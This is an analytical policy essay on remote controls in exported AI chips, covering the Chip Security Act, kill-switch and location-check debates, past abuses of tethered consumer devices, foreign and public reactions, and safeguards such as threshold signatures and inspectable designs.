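Companies that rented out laptops installed software from a firm called DesignerWare to locate and lock computers whose renters had stopped paying. An added feature, Detective Mode, could also record what people typed and take pictures through the camera. A couple in Wyoming learned of the feature in 2010, when a shop manager who had come to repossess their laptop showed them a photograph the laptop had taken. The FTC found that the software had captured passwords, medical records and pictures of people undressed, and banned the practice in a settlement.

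In *The Internet of Torts*, law professor Rebecca Crootof calls the remote alteration or deactivation of a device "remote interference." A person injured by it may have no good claim against the company, because the contract usually limits the company's liability. Warranty law was developed for goods, so the company can argue that it doesn't apply to the withdrawal of a service. If the customer accepted terms that mentioned remote deactivation, the company can also argue consent, which defeats the older claims for interfering with someone's property. Crootof proposes wider liability, so that companies would have to consider foreseeable harm before acting. Her theory covers the women in Las Vegas well, but it offers less to the owner of an AI chip that a government has disabled, because governments usually have some immunity from lawsuits over policy decisions.

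### Whether the argument carries over to AI chips

The argument from these cases to AI chips has four premises:

1. Controllers often find new uses for a tether after the sale.
2. They adopt a new use if they gain from it and owners cannot easily refuse.
3. Whoever controlled AI chips would have similar reasons to expand the control.
4. The controls proposed for chips would be capable of the new uses.

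These cases show that companies sometimes expand their control over devices, but not how often. Journalists report when a company starts charging for a hub, but nobody counts the makers that never widen their control. Some expansions also failed, as when Amazon promised to stop and BMW dropped its subscription.

The second premise fits the consumer cases closely. PlayStation owners could refuse the update only by giving up much of the console, and no individual owner of an HP printer had enough at stake to sue alone. Companies that buy AI chips are in a stronger position. A cloud company spending a billion dollars can negotiate terms before it buys, employ engineers to examine the firmware and pay for years of litigation. But it could not negotiate away a legal requirement, and it would have few other suppliers.

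The third premise looks weakest at first, because a government doesn't earn a profit from ink. But governments have reasons of their own, and recent cases show them acting on several:

- **Revenue and trade bargaining.** In August 2025, Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain AI chips sold in China in return for export licences. The government had justified the restriction on grounds of national security.
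- **Pressure on allies.** In March 2025, while pressing Ukraine to negotiate with Russia, the United States suspended Ukrainian accounts on a government system that supplied commercial satellite images.
- **Sanctions.** After the United States imposed sanctions on the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, the Associated Press reported in May 2025 that he had lost access to his Microsoft email. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court as a whole.
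- **Domestic surveillance.** Singapore promised in 2020 that data from its Covid contact-tracing app and tokens would serve only to trace contacts. In January 2021 a minister told parliament that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations, and they had already done so in a murder case. A new law then limited this to serious crimes.

In each of these cases, a government used a control or a store of data that it already had, though none involved a lock in a chip. Chip permits would give a government another such instrument. They would act faster than an export ban, which stops only future deliveries, because withholding permits would also stop chips that an ally had already installed from working.

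The motive of domestic surveillance is harder to connect to current American plans because the Chip Security Act exempts chips inside the United States. But a scheme to detect large training runs everywhere would have to include those chips.

Whether a control is capable of a new use depends on which of the four powers it gives.

| Power | Abuse it makes easy | Consumer case | Possible counterpart in AI chips | Would the owner notice? |
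|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the device | Rejecting other companies' parts, charging for resale | HP cartridges, Peloton's fee | Refusing to support chips that somebody has resold or repaired | Yes |
| Receive reports | Surveillance | Detective Mode on rented laptops | Learning how quickly a competitor or an ally is adding computing power | Probably not |
| Permit operation | Charging again, coercion | Cars that won't start after a late payment | Withholding renewals during a trade dispute | Yes, at the latest when a permit expires |
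| Change or disable the device | Removing features, blocking repair | Sony's removal of Linux | An update that slows the chips of one country | Yes, though perhaps not the cause |

Misuse of the weakest controls, which only report information, is harder for owners to notice. Customers discovered most of the consumer abuses because a device stopped doing something, but a device keeps working normally when its reports are misused. The couple in Wyoming found out only because the shop manager showed them the webcam picture. If an agency passed location data on AI chips to trade negotiators, the owners might never learn of it. Still, a rough location reveals much less than a webcam picture, and an owner who noticed nothing might also have suffered very little.

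### From reporting to disabling

Opponents of location checks fear that a chip that now only reports will later gain an off-switch. Phones and cars offer precedents. From 2009 Apple offered a service that could locate and erase a lost iPhone. A thief could still set up the erased phone as new, so four years later Apple added Activation Lock to prevent that. General Motors' OnStar could locate stolen cars for about a decade before it could also slow one down during a police chase. Most owners welcomed both changes, but in each case the controller added a stronger power because finding the device was not enough to recover it or make it useless to a thief.

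Large ships on international voyages have had to carry transponders since the mid-2000s, mainly to avoid collisions. Governments now also use the signals to find ships that evade sanctions. The transponders still cannot stop a ship. Navies can intercept ships at sea, which may be one reason nobody has needed a remote switch.

Changing an AI chip that reports its location into one that can be disabled takes little technical work. Somebody has to write firmware that stops the chip when a location check fails, the maker has to sign it, and the owner has to install it. A maker that can update its chips can already do the first two, whether or not the chips report their location. The third is harder because an owner who is content with the old firmware can decline the update.

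A compulsory location check would weaken that protection. The government could refuse to accept reports from old firmware, and an owner who declined the update would look like a smuggler. The check would also create a list of chips and owners, servers, and an agency used to running them, which is most of what a later government would need for an off-switch.

Location reporting doesn't make remote disabling inevitable, but the pressure to adopt it would probably be greatest if location checks disappointed. CSET expects the checks to produce leads, which an understaffed export-control bureau would then have to investigate. If a shortage of inspectors meant that thousands of alarms led to few penalties, a switch that disabled chips without an investigation would look attractive. The case for it would be weaker if inspectors followed up the alarms and smuggling fell.

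### The clause on later mechanisms

The Chip Security Act is a test of this because it has always provided for a second round of mechanisms. The May 2025 Senate text gave the Commerce Secretary one year to consider what to add to the first location checks. The permitted aims ranged from compliance and smuggling to "any national security or foreign policy objective of the United States" that the Secretary considered appropriate. The study was to include ways to verify what a chip was computing and to modify illegally acquired chips. If the Secretary found a mechanism appropriate, exported chips would have to include it, without another vote in Congress.

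The Center for Cybersecurity Policy read this as a step that could lead to workload checks, slower chips and kill switches. That is a fair reading of the Senate text, which contained no disclaimer about kill switches. Limiting modification to illegally acquired chips would have reassured honest owners less than it might seem. Every exported chip would still have needed the feature, because nobody knows at the factory which chips will be diverted.

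Supporters, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, point to the later clause that disclaims kill switches. The legislative history partly supports them, because Congress narrowed the power before anybody could use it. The House draft of July 2025, posted by the House Rules Committee, replaced "secondary requirements" with the milder "enhancements", and a version from August 2025 gave the Secretary two years for the assessment and required "robust consultation with the public". In March 2026, FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, still listed the assessment among its provisions, but by June the bill no longer included workload checks or chip modification.

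The disclaimer still leaves two ways for Commerce to expand its power. It does not forbid a kill switch, so Commerce could order one under its other export powers or the remaining catch-all for other methods. It also deals with interference in how a chip works, so it does not restrict new uses of location reports. The Senate text would have let Commerce keep a record of every covered chip's location and current user. An official would not need a new mechanism to use such a record in trade talks.

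### A chipmaker behind a mandate

A government mandate could also benefit the company that builds the chips, as emissions rules benefited John Deere. Makers of diesel equipment have to meet these rules, and an engine may cut its own power when its emissions system fails. Restarting a machine after such a shutdown could require a visit from an authorised dealer, so a safeguard with a public purpose brought work to Deere's dealers. The FTC settlement obliges Deere to let farmers and independent mechanics restart the machines.

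A chipmaker could do something similar with resale. Suppose a law required each new owner of a chip to register it with the maker, so that location alarms went to the right company. The maker would need to charge for this work, but it might charge more than its costs. A fee of $1,000 a chip would bring in $100 million a year on 100,000 resales. The maker could also push buyers towards new chips by processing transfers slowly or refusing to support old chips, and all of these practices would look like caution about smuggling.

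Repair raises a harder problem because the maker would have both security and commercial reasons to restrict it. Manufacturers of many products claim that outside repair is dangerous, but an FTC report found "scant evidence" for this, according to Communications of the ACM. The claim would have more substance for AI chips. A FlexHEG enclosure is meant to respond to any opening as an attack, and an independent mechanic has to open it to replace a faulty part. If the maker alone could reset the enclosure afterwards, the government would have given it a monopoly on repairs. A new criminal offence of tampering with export controls would strengthen that monopoly unless it exempted approved workshops.

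Paid unlocking would be easy to add as well. A chip that checks a permit for how much computation it may do could check another for its top speed, and Intel has already sold processor features this way. A regulator might not object, since the extra permit would not interfere with export control. Customers could complain to competition authorities, but the FTC took 18 months to settle with Deere, and Sony's customers waited eight years. If the price of computing power fell by 30% a year, an AI chip would lose about 40% of its value in 18 months and 94% in eight years.

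## How buyers, publics and foreign governments react

A lawsuit over a tether can take years, but customers who hear about a control before they buy can refuse the product. At least three times, the prospect that customers would refuse helped defeat a control that a government or a large company wanted.

### Three controls that failed

The Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip in April 1993. The chip encrypted telephone calls with Skipjack, an algorithm the National Security Agency had designed and kept secret. Each chip had its own key, and the government held a copy in two halves, one at the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the other at the Treasury. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could obtain both halves and decrypt the calls. Nobody had to buy the chip, but the administration hoped government orders would make it the standard.

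Every encrypted call had to begin with a 128-bit block that identified the chip and contained the key for that call in a form only the government could unlock. The receiving chip would decrypt nothing until it had checked a 16-bit checksum in this block. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that the checksum was too short. A random block had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing, so a computer could try random blocks until one worked. On Blaze's test equipment this took about 40 minutes on average. That is too long to wait before a phone call, but people could have used the method to protect email and stored files with strong encryption that the police could not unlock.

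Civil-liberties groups, cryptographers and much of the software industry opposed the Clipper chip, and one petition against it gathered about 50,000 signatures. In a Time/CNN poll of March 1994, 80% of Americans opposed it after the pollster explained it. The only significant customer was the Justice Department, which ordered about 9,000 phones containing the chip. By 1996 the project had effectively ended.

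Intel made a much smaller mistake in January 1999, when it announced that every Pentium III processor would have a 96-bit serial number that software could read. Intel said the number would make online shopping safer and help companies keep track of their computers. Privacy groups feared that websites would use it to track people across the web, and they called for a boycott within days. Intel agreed to ship the processor with the number switched off, but the German magazine *c't* soon reported that software could switch it back on. In April 2000 Intel confirmed that its next processor would not have the number. The boycott can't have hurt sales much, since Intel had record revenue in 1999. The company seems to have dropped the number because it brought bad publicity and few customers wanted it.

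Microsoft retreated fastest. In June 2013 it said that its forthcoming Xbox One console would have to go online at least once every 24 hours to keep playing games, and that publishers could restrict the resale of discs. Four days later, Sony announced that its PlayStation 4 would have neither restriction and would cost $100 less. Microsoft dropped the plan on 19 June, five months before the console went on sale. Customers also lost two planned features that relied on the online check, which were playing without the disc and sharing games with up to ten family members.

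### Repair locks, consoles and phones

Owners of tractors, phones and cars often discovered a repair lock only when something broke, by which time they had already paid. Many of them turned to lawmakers. Massachusetts voters approved a right to repair for cars in 2012 with 86% of the vote, but most laws on electronics took another decade. These are among the main ones in force in 2026:

| Law | In force since | What it does |
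|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts, cars | 2012, extended by voters in 2020 | Gives owners and independent workshops access to diagnostic data, including data that cars send wirelessly |
| New York, electronics | December 2023 | Requires makers to supply parts, tools and manuals; leaves out products sold under business-to-business contracts |
| California and Minnesota, electronics | July 2024 | Require makers to supply parts, tools and manuals |
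| Colorado, farm machinery and electronics | January 2024 and January 2026 | Requires the same and restricts locks that reject unapproved parts |
| Oregon, electronics | January 2025 | Requires the same and restricts such locks |
| Washington, electronics | January 2026 | Requires the same and restricts such locks |
| Texas, electronics | September 2026 | Requires makers to supply parts, tools and manuals |
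| European Union, listed household products | July 2026 | Makes manufacturers offer repairs at a reasonable price and bars software that obstructs repair without good reason |

These laws leave the tether in place and give more people the tools to work with it. New York's law doesn't require manufacturers to provide codes that bypass a security lock. Operators of AI chips may get limited help from these laws, since several cover mainly consumer goods.

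Other locks have caused far less trouble. Games consoles have rejected unapproved software since the 1980s, and Apple has controlled which apps run on the iPhone since it opened its app store in 2008. Consoles and iPhones have still sold in enormous numbers. Regulators have objected more than customers have. The European Union's Digital Markets Act has required Apple to allow competing app stores in the EU since March 2024.

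### Why some controls are accepted

| Control | Benefit the owner could see | Alternative without it | When buyers learned of it | Who held the power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper chip (refused) | Strong encryption for calls | Other encryption products, some of them free | Before purchase | The US government |
| Pentium III serial number (refused) | Very little | Processors from AMD | Before purchase | Any software that could read it |
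| Xbox One online check (refused) | Family sharing, no need for discs | PlayStation 4 | Before purchase | Microsoft |
| Repair locks (contested, then regulated) | Little | Often only products with similar locks | Often at the first repair | The manufacturer |
| Consoles' block on unapproved software (accepted) | Cheap hardware, less cheating | A personal computer | Before purchase | The manufacturer |
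| iPhone app control and Activation Lock (accepted) | Fewer malicious apps, less theft | Android phones | Before purchase | Apple, though the owner has the password for Activation Lock |

A visible benefit helps people accept a control but is not enough, since the Clipper chip and the Xbox One both offered one and still met resistance. The benefit also had to go to the person being controlled. Activation Lock protects the phone's owner from a thief, whereas the Clipper chip's key escrow was useful only to the police.

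Buyers knew about all three rejected controls in advance, which is why they could reject them. Owners who discover a control after the sale can do little except complain, sue or campaign for a law. Hiding a control may therefore work commercially for a while but lead to a longer fight later.

To refuse a restriction, buyers also need an alternative. Sony's announcement made Microsoft's position untenable within days. But Sony has now said it will stop making discs for new games by 2028, and players may then have to accept much of what they refused in 2013. Buyers who have an alternative don't always refuse, though, as the iPhone shows.

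Six cases are too few to distinguish between the four explanations, and they may overrepresent failures, which people remember better than controls that nobody noticed. The cases still suggest that buyers would resist a rule covering every American chipmaker less than one covering only Nvidia, because they could not escape the broader rule by switching to AMD.

Nvidia's own location tool has followed the pattern of the accepted controls. When the company described the software in December 2025, Tom's Hardware pointed out that it was opt-in, which limited its use against smugglers. Converge Digest (2026) reported in May that the finished service, Fleet Intelligence, was free and monitored the health of a customer's chips. This gave owners a reason to install it unrelated to export controls. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* on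 30 November that Nvidia would make the tool compulsory for overseas neoclouds. These customers depend on Nvidia for scarce chips, so they are poorly placed to refuse. It is too early to know whether any will leave.

### Whether the Chip Security Act is another Clipper chip

Nvidia writes that the Clipper chip "represented everything wrong with built-in backdoors". It says researchers found flaws that could let malicious parties tamper with the system, the stored keys were a central weakness that adversaries could exploit, and users lost confidence simply because the government had access.

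The last two points are fair. The first is misleading, because the flaw Blaze found let users keep the encryption while blocking the government's access. It did not let a spy read anyone's messages. For AI chips, it is better evidence that owners will evade a control than that criminals will exploit one.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that the comparison with the Clipper chip fails in three ways. A location check can arrive as a software update, while the Clipper chip was new hardware. The check cannot read what a chip is computing, but the Clipper chip was meant to let the government read private conversations. Companies would also run the check openly, whereas Clipper was a classified program with a secret algorithm.

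The second difference matters most. Someone who defeated the security of a location check might learn roughly where a data centre was, whereas stolen Clipper keys could have been used to listen to calls. There would also be no central stock of secret keys to steal, since each AI chip keeps its own.

The other two differences are less reassuring than the group suggests. A check that needs no new hardware can also be added to chips that customers have already bought, which could surprise them. The Clipper program was less secret than the group implies, since the White House announced it publicly and named the agencies that would hold the keys, and people still distrusted it. Clipper was also voluntary, a difference in its favour that the group overlooks. Under the Chip Security Act, an exporter could not opt out of whatever the Commerce Department required, although the Department could choose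 to require only audits.

The foreign buyer's position carries over best to AI chips. A German company in 1994 had no reason to want a telephone whose encryption keys were held by the American government, however carefully American law protected Americans. A foreign owner of AI chips would likewise have to trust officials it could not vote out. It would also have to consider that the rules might become stricter. Newsroom America reports that Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the Act, intends to introduce a stricter bill in the new year that would require licences to operate advanced chips. Under that bill, a chip would have to pass a check before it could connect.

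Offline licensing resembles the Clipper chip more closely than a location check does, because the authoriser would hold keys that every owner depended on, and their theft or misuse could affect all the chips at once. But a licensing key could only start or stop a chip and, unlike a Clipper key, could not decrypt the owner's data.

### China's accusations over the H20

China has already accused Nvidia of selling a chip, the H20, with capabilities that American lawmakers were only discussing. Nvidia had designed the H20, a weaker model, to comply with earlier export limits.

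- **April 2025.** The United States began requiring a licence for the H20, which stopped sales to China. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion worth in the quarter before the restriction took full effect.
- **Mid-July.** Nvidia said that Washington had promised to grant licences. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said on television that China would get only Nvidia's "fourth best" chip and that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.
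- **31 July.** China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over what it called "serious security issues". According to the news report quoted by Schneier (2025), in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, it said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could track their location and be shut down remotely.
- **August.** Bloomberg reported that officials had urged Chinese companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. Nvidia told some suppliers to stop making parts for it.
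- **September.** The Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China.
- **November.** Nvidia reported only about $50 million in H20 sales for its latest quarter. Reuters reported that China had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips.
- **January 2026.** The United States reopened a route for sales of the H200, a much stronger chip, a change described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). By the end of the month China had let three of its largest technology companies buy it, according to Reuters reporting relayed by the Washington Examiner.

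The regulator published no test results and identified no flaw. It asked Nvidia for an explanation and documents, and Nvidia denied having any backdoor. In a comment under Schneier's post, a reader quoted Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, who was "skeptical" because the announcement had so little detail. Another reader asked how a shutdown command would reach a chip in a Chinese server farm that blocked outside connections. An expiring permit would avoid that problem because the chip would stop working without a command, but nobody has shown that the H20 requires such a permit.

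The accusation may have come from American politics. In May 2025 Reuters had reported that Foster was planning a bill to track chips and to stop unlicensed ones from starting up. Foster said much of the tracking technology was already in Nvidia's chips, and independent experts agreed. The regulator never named its own experts, but its two charges closely match the two parts of the bill. If they came from there, the regulator turned a proposal for future chips into a claim about existing ones.

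Distrust can't explain everything China did next. A government that feared hidden switches would have had as much reason to fear the H200, which came from the same company under the same American laws, yet China approved some H200 purchases. The rule for state-funded data centres excluded foreign chips whether or not anyone suspected them, as one would expect from a policy to build up Chinese manufacturers. The H20 was also easier to give up because it is much slower. It performs about 150 trillion 16-bit operations a second, against roughly 800 trillion for Huawei's Ascend 910C and 1,000 trillion for the H200.

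Private buyers seem to have worried less than the regulator. Those who paid extra for smuggled chips presumably wanted the computing power more than they feared an American kill switch.

Security may still have been a real motive. Even without proof that a switch existed, a Chinese official could have been uneasy about depending on an adversary's chips while the adversary's lawmakers were discussing such a switch. But the collapse of H20 sales is not a reliable measure of how many customers a location check would drive away, because Chinese industrial policy, American licensing and national pride all influenced sales in the same few months.

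### Chinese buses and American software

In 2025 Ruter, Oslo's public transport authority, took two electric buses into a mine to isolate them from outside signals. One came from the Chinese maker Yutong and the other from the Dutch maker VDL. Yutong could reach its bus over the mobile network to update software and diagnose faults. This access extended to the system that controlled the battery and power supply, so Ruter concluded that Yutong could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable. The VDL bus had no remote updates.

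Ruter found no sign that Yutong had misused this access, and Yutong said it used the data only for maintenance and improvement. Transport authorities in Denmark and Britain still began to examine their own Chinese buses. Ruter kept its fleet but announced stricter security requirements for future purchases and plans for firewalls. It also said it wanted to be able to inspect updates before they reached the buses.

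The buses' ordinary maintenance link caused alarm because of where the manufacturer was based, even though the buses had no secret off-switch. Foreign buyers of AI chips may likewise judge a control by everything its firmware could be made to do, even if the law describes it as a location check. But Ruter, unlike the Chinese regulator, tested the product and published what it found. American chipmakers could invite similar tests, and buyers who can inspect and delay updates have less to fear from them.

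Europeans have similar worries about the United States. In March 2025, after Washington briefly cut off intelligence to Ukraine, politicians in several countries asked whether it could disable the F-35 fighter jets it had sold them. The Pentagon denied that the jets had a kill switch, but they would still be hard to keep flying without American software updates and spare parts. That June, a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the American government without France's consent. The dispute over the International Criminal Court prosecutor's email made these worries more concrete.

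So far these fears have changed Europe's plans more than its purchases. Synergy Research estimated in 2025 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about 70% of the European cloud market, while European providers had 15%. Some public bodies, including the German state of Schleswig-Holstein, have moved to open-source office software, but replacing a data centre full of Nvidia chips would be much harder.

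### Whether customers would turn to Huawei

The argument that tracking would drive away customers has some merit. Transformer describes the risk that foreign governments will distrust tracked chips and move away from American technology, which would defeat a policy meant to make the world rely on it. Tracking would then be useless too, since chips bought from Huawei instead would not send data to the US government. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group quoted by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, says tracking requirements could "make U.S. semiconductor companies less competitive".

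Foreign buyers could switch from Nvidia to Huawei on a large scale only if Huawei had enough chips to sell. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations forecast in December 2025 that the chips Huawei made in 2026 would have only about 4% of the total computing power of Nvidia's. If customers outside the United States and China take 30% of Nvidia's output, Huawei could replace only about 13% of their purchases, even if it exported everything it made. Most of its chips stay in China, where demand exceeds supply.

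Huawei's Ascend 910C is also slower than Nvidia's B200, which belongs to the Blackwell generation that China cannot legally buy. The B200 performs roughly 2,250 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, nearly three times as many as the 910C. A buyer could make up the difference with more Huawei chips, but would need more electricity and would have to rewrite software made for Nvidia's. The US Commerce Department also warned in May 2025 that using Ascend chips might break American export rules, which gives foreign companies with American business another reason for caution.

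A location check alone would therefore probably drive away few customers in the next year or two. But a government that expects to depend on its data centres for hospitals, banks or defence might pay a great deal to avoid chips with an off-switch, and could start now on a replacement that takes ten years. Huawei's small output gives Washington time, but it is little evidence of what buyers would choose if they had an alternative.

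The comparison also depends on what Washington would do without checks. If it imposed the broad restrictions that the Center for AI Safety Action Fund warns about, a buyer in Malaysia might much prefer a tracked chip to one it could not import. For a buyer in Germany, who could probably have had the chip anyway, tracking is only a drawback. Much of the lost trade with China would come from the export bans themselves. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that congressional leaders have agreed to attach three chip-export bills to the annual defence bill. One would block Blackwell-class sales to China for at least 18 months, and another is presumably the Chip Security Act.

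### The American public and Plan A

No pollster seems to have asked the public about location checks or off-switches in AI chips. The nearest recent figures are about exports and come from questions the Reagan Foundation asked in its *2026 Reagan National Defense Survey* (2026), in the days after the November midterm elections. IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reports that 57% of Americans supported strict limits on sales of the most advanced AI chips to China and 36% opposed them. On another question, 64% wanted semiconductor trade policy to put preventing a Chinese military advantage first, while 24% preferred to let American firms sell abroad. People who want fewer chips to reach China might well accept a tracker in exported ones, but the survey does not show that they would. It gives even less reason to think they would accept an off-switch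 that also worked in the United States.

The reaction to *Plan A* suggests some of the objections a wider scheme would meet. Critics called the plan's chip rules an "Orwellian dystopia" and a "global panopticon", and Scott Alexander wrote his Astral Codex Ten post in response. He notes that the Trump administration had quietly imposed several comparable rules in January 2026, including bank-style identity checks on chipmakers' customers and tests of chips by outside laboratories. As far as he knows, none of *Plan A*'s critics had mentioned them. Those rules applied to companies that sell chips to China, so ordinary computer owners had no reason to notice.

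Home computers provoked the strongest feelings, because *Plan A* might eventually lead to a tax on new ones or to redesigned chips that could not train AI. One reader who commented on the Astral Codex Ten post had built a desktop computer from cheap old server hardware, and feared having to register a powerful home machine or give it up. The same reader already bought AMD graphics cards to avoid Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining, a small but direct example of a chipmaker losing a customer because of a control.

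Other readers doubted that a chip incapable of training AI could exist, since AI and computer graphics both rely largely on the same kind of arithmetic. One predicted that chipmakers would design products just below the legal threshold, AI developers would buy those instead, and officials would respond by regulating more and more ordinary computers. Something like the first two steps has already happened with export controls, since Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with them. Defenders replied that regulators could target features that matter much more to AI than to games, and that inconveniencing a few hobbyists mattered little compared with a threat to everyone.

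Alexander answers that home computers are far below the limit. The largest training run so far on machines in scattered locations reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model, and it used specialised AI chips. One reader complained that a forum for the blog's followers had about 250 posts on whether people could still build gaming PCs, but only about one pointing out that the proposed rules would not affect consumer graphics cards.

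These readers are more technical than most people and chose to comment, so they don't represent the public. But the Clipper chip suggests how quickly such a minority can matter. Few Americans were interested in encrypted telephones in 1993, but within a year specialists had explained the chip in terms of people's own phone calls. A proposal that affected people's own computers would be at least as easy to explain.

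## Whether design and law can bind whoever holds the control

Amazon promised to stop deleting purchased books from Kindles, but it kept the ability to delete them, so customers had to rely on a court to enforce the promise. A limit on whoever controls an AI chip can likewise be a rule that somebody has to enforce, or it can be built into the hardware so that it holds without anyone enforcing it. Most proposed safeguards combine the two, and nearly all of them take away some power that the controller might need against a smuggler or a hostile state.

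### Leaving out the power to disable

The simplest safeguard is a chip that can report its location but has no circuit or instruction for stopping it remotely. If Futurehome's hubs had worked this way, the company's new owners could not have disabled them to collect an annual fee. But a smuggled chip would keep its full value, and nobody could use the control to halt a dangerous training run.

A firmware update could later add the ability to disable the AI chip. A designer could prevent this by putting the location key in a separate small processor with no connection to the chip's power supply, clock or firmware. But that processor would prove only its own location, and a smuggler could leave it behind at the approved data centre. Designing the chip to run only with this processor attached would address that problem, but it would also restore the ability to disable the chip.

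Another approach is to let owners refuse updates. They would then install only updates that gave them more freedom, so the rules could only become more permissive. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, call this a ratchet. But owners could also refuse patches for security flaws.

Aarne and Petrie also describe a baseline of computation that a chip would always allow, which they compare to a bill of rights. A chip whose rules had expired could still run any program as part of a small enough cluster, and could keep running certain models that the authorities had once approved. A hospital with a few chips could therefore keep using them, while a large training run would stop. They expect this baseline to be very hard to build into early versions.

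The Chip Security Act's kill-switch clause protects owners less than any of these designs, since it establishes only that the Act does not require a kill switch. Congress also passes a defence bill every year, so a later one could require it. Momentum is currently towards tighter controls. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support on 3 December 2026 for adding several chip bills to this year's package.

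### Several keys instead of one

The former employee who disabled more than 100 cars in Texas needed only one colleague's password. A threshold signature would have required several people to agree, because it is a digital signature that a minimum number of key holders, such as any three out of five, must produce together.

Suppose the secret key is the number 7. A dealer picks a curve that has the value 7 at *x* = 0, such as

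*y* = 7 + 2*x* + *x*²

and gives each of the five holders one point on it. At *x* = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the values are 10, 15, 22, 31 and 42. Any three points fix the curve and therefore the secret. The first three holders, for example, can calculate 3 × 10 − 3 × 15 + 22 = 7. Two holders cannot work it out, because a curve of this kind runs through their two points for every possible secret.

Real systems use enormous numbers, and in a true threshold signature the holders never assemble the key. Each holder computes part of the signature, and the parts combine into one that the chip can check with a single public key. Systems for guarding digital money also let members replace one another and refresh their shares without revealing the secret, according to *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (2026). They can require more approvals for larger transactions. A system for AI chips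 might similarly require two signatures to stop one chip and all five to stop every chip in a country.

Raising the threshold makes misuse harder and deadlock more likely. In the table, each of the five holders has a 10% chance of going along with a wrongful shutdown and a 10% chance of being unable or unwilling to sign a justified one.

| Signatures needed | Chance that a wrongful shutdown succeeds | Chance that a justified shutdown fails |
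|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

These figures apply only if the holders decide independently. Five agencies of one government, or five close allies, might all give in to the same pressure, and then five keys would protect owners little better than one.

The effect reverses if the signatures are for permits to keep running, because a higher threshold then means that fewer refusals stop the chip.

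Aarne and Petrie suggest that FlexHEG, the design in which a second processor enforces rules, could accept a permit from any one of several major states. A chip would then be disabled only if all of them refused. Changes to the rules would need every approver's signature, and each set of rules would expire after perhaps three months. A majority could extend the existing rules, so that one approver could not shut everything down by refusing to sign. With only three approvers, though, two could still force concessions from the third.

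*Plan A* follows the opposite rule, allowing either the United States or China to call a halt. Under FlexHEG's rule, a data centre in Malaysia would be protected from an American shutdown as long as one other major power was willing to license it, but China could also license its own forbidden training run. *Plan A* would let the United States stop that run, but it would also let either government shut down the other's data centres during an unrelated dispute.

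Fear of retaliation would discourage such a shutdown only while both governments depended on the chips. Aarne and Petrie worry about an approver that secretly unlocks its own chips and then refuses to sign for everyone else's. A compulsory hearing before any halt would reduce the risk of abuse, but a dangerous run might finish before the hearing did. Scott Alexander says in a footnote to his Astral Codex Ten post that *Plan A*'s cryptographic version might not be ready in time, in which case cruder kill switches would have to replace it.

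A threshold also offers no protection if somebody can bypass it. *The Native-Signature Boundary in Post-Quantum Distributed Authorization* (2026) explains that the threshold in Safe, a type of shared account for digital money, stops one person from acting alone only if no add-on or administrator can bypass the vote. On an AI chip, the maker could use its firmware key to sign an update that ignored the vote, so updates would need the same approvals as shutdowns. But *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that an update can change how the chip authorises later updates, so three signatories out of five could vote to let one of them act alone from then on.

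### Designs that buyers can inspect

The Polish railway companies that bought Newag's trains needed hackers to find what made the trains lock. With the source code, their own engineers could have searched for dates and map coordinates before the companies paid. A seller might install something other than the code it publishes, so a chip's buyer also has to compile the published code and check that its fingerprint matches the one the chip reports through remote attestation.

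Aarne and Petrie mention several open projects, including OpenTitan and Caliptra, that could supply secure components. But reviewers can miss a well-hidden weakness. People have long speculated that the US National Security Agency planted subtle flaws in two American encryption standards. To guard against this, rival states could design the parts together and justify every choice to each other. Alternatively, two blocs could each build a security processor, and the device would lock if the processors' outputs differed. Aarne and Petrie think buyers could tolerate the cost of security rising from, say, 5% to 10% of the chip's price.

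Somebody also has to check that the factory made what the designers drew. If inspectors examine a random share *p* of finished chips in detail, the chance that they catch at least one of *n* compromised chips is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

Aarne and Petrie propose examining one in every 1,000 chips. That would give a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 bad chips, but less than a 10% chance of catching a batch of 100. A single bad chip may be enough to steal a powerful model.

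Open designs would also show smugglers how the lock works, though a lock that depends on secrecy is a poor one anyway. Giving buyers time to inspect each update would weaken enforcement more, because known flaws would stay open during the inspection. Installing an emergency patch before anyone has time to inspect it would defeat the safeguard.

### An operator apart from the seller and the state

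HP's printers rejected other companies' ink because the firm that controlled the updates also sold cartridges. CSET recommends that a certified third party run the location servers, which would remove that kind of motive. This arrangement would be somewhat slower and more expensive, and would create another organisation that could leak data. It would also have to be built from scratch. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that the US government has no system for accrediting outside auditors of chip exports.

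Separating the operator from the state is harder. In CSET's plan, BIS would certify the operator and could presumably withdraw the certificate if the operator refused a request. CSET also leaves open whether BIS, the chip designers or third parties should report chips that are out of place. BIS does not always act independently either. When BIS (2026) announced the November rule on remote access to chips, it said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule.

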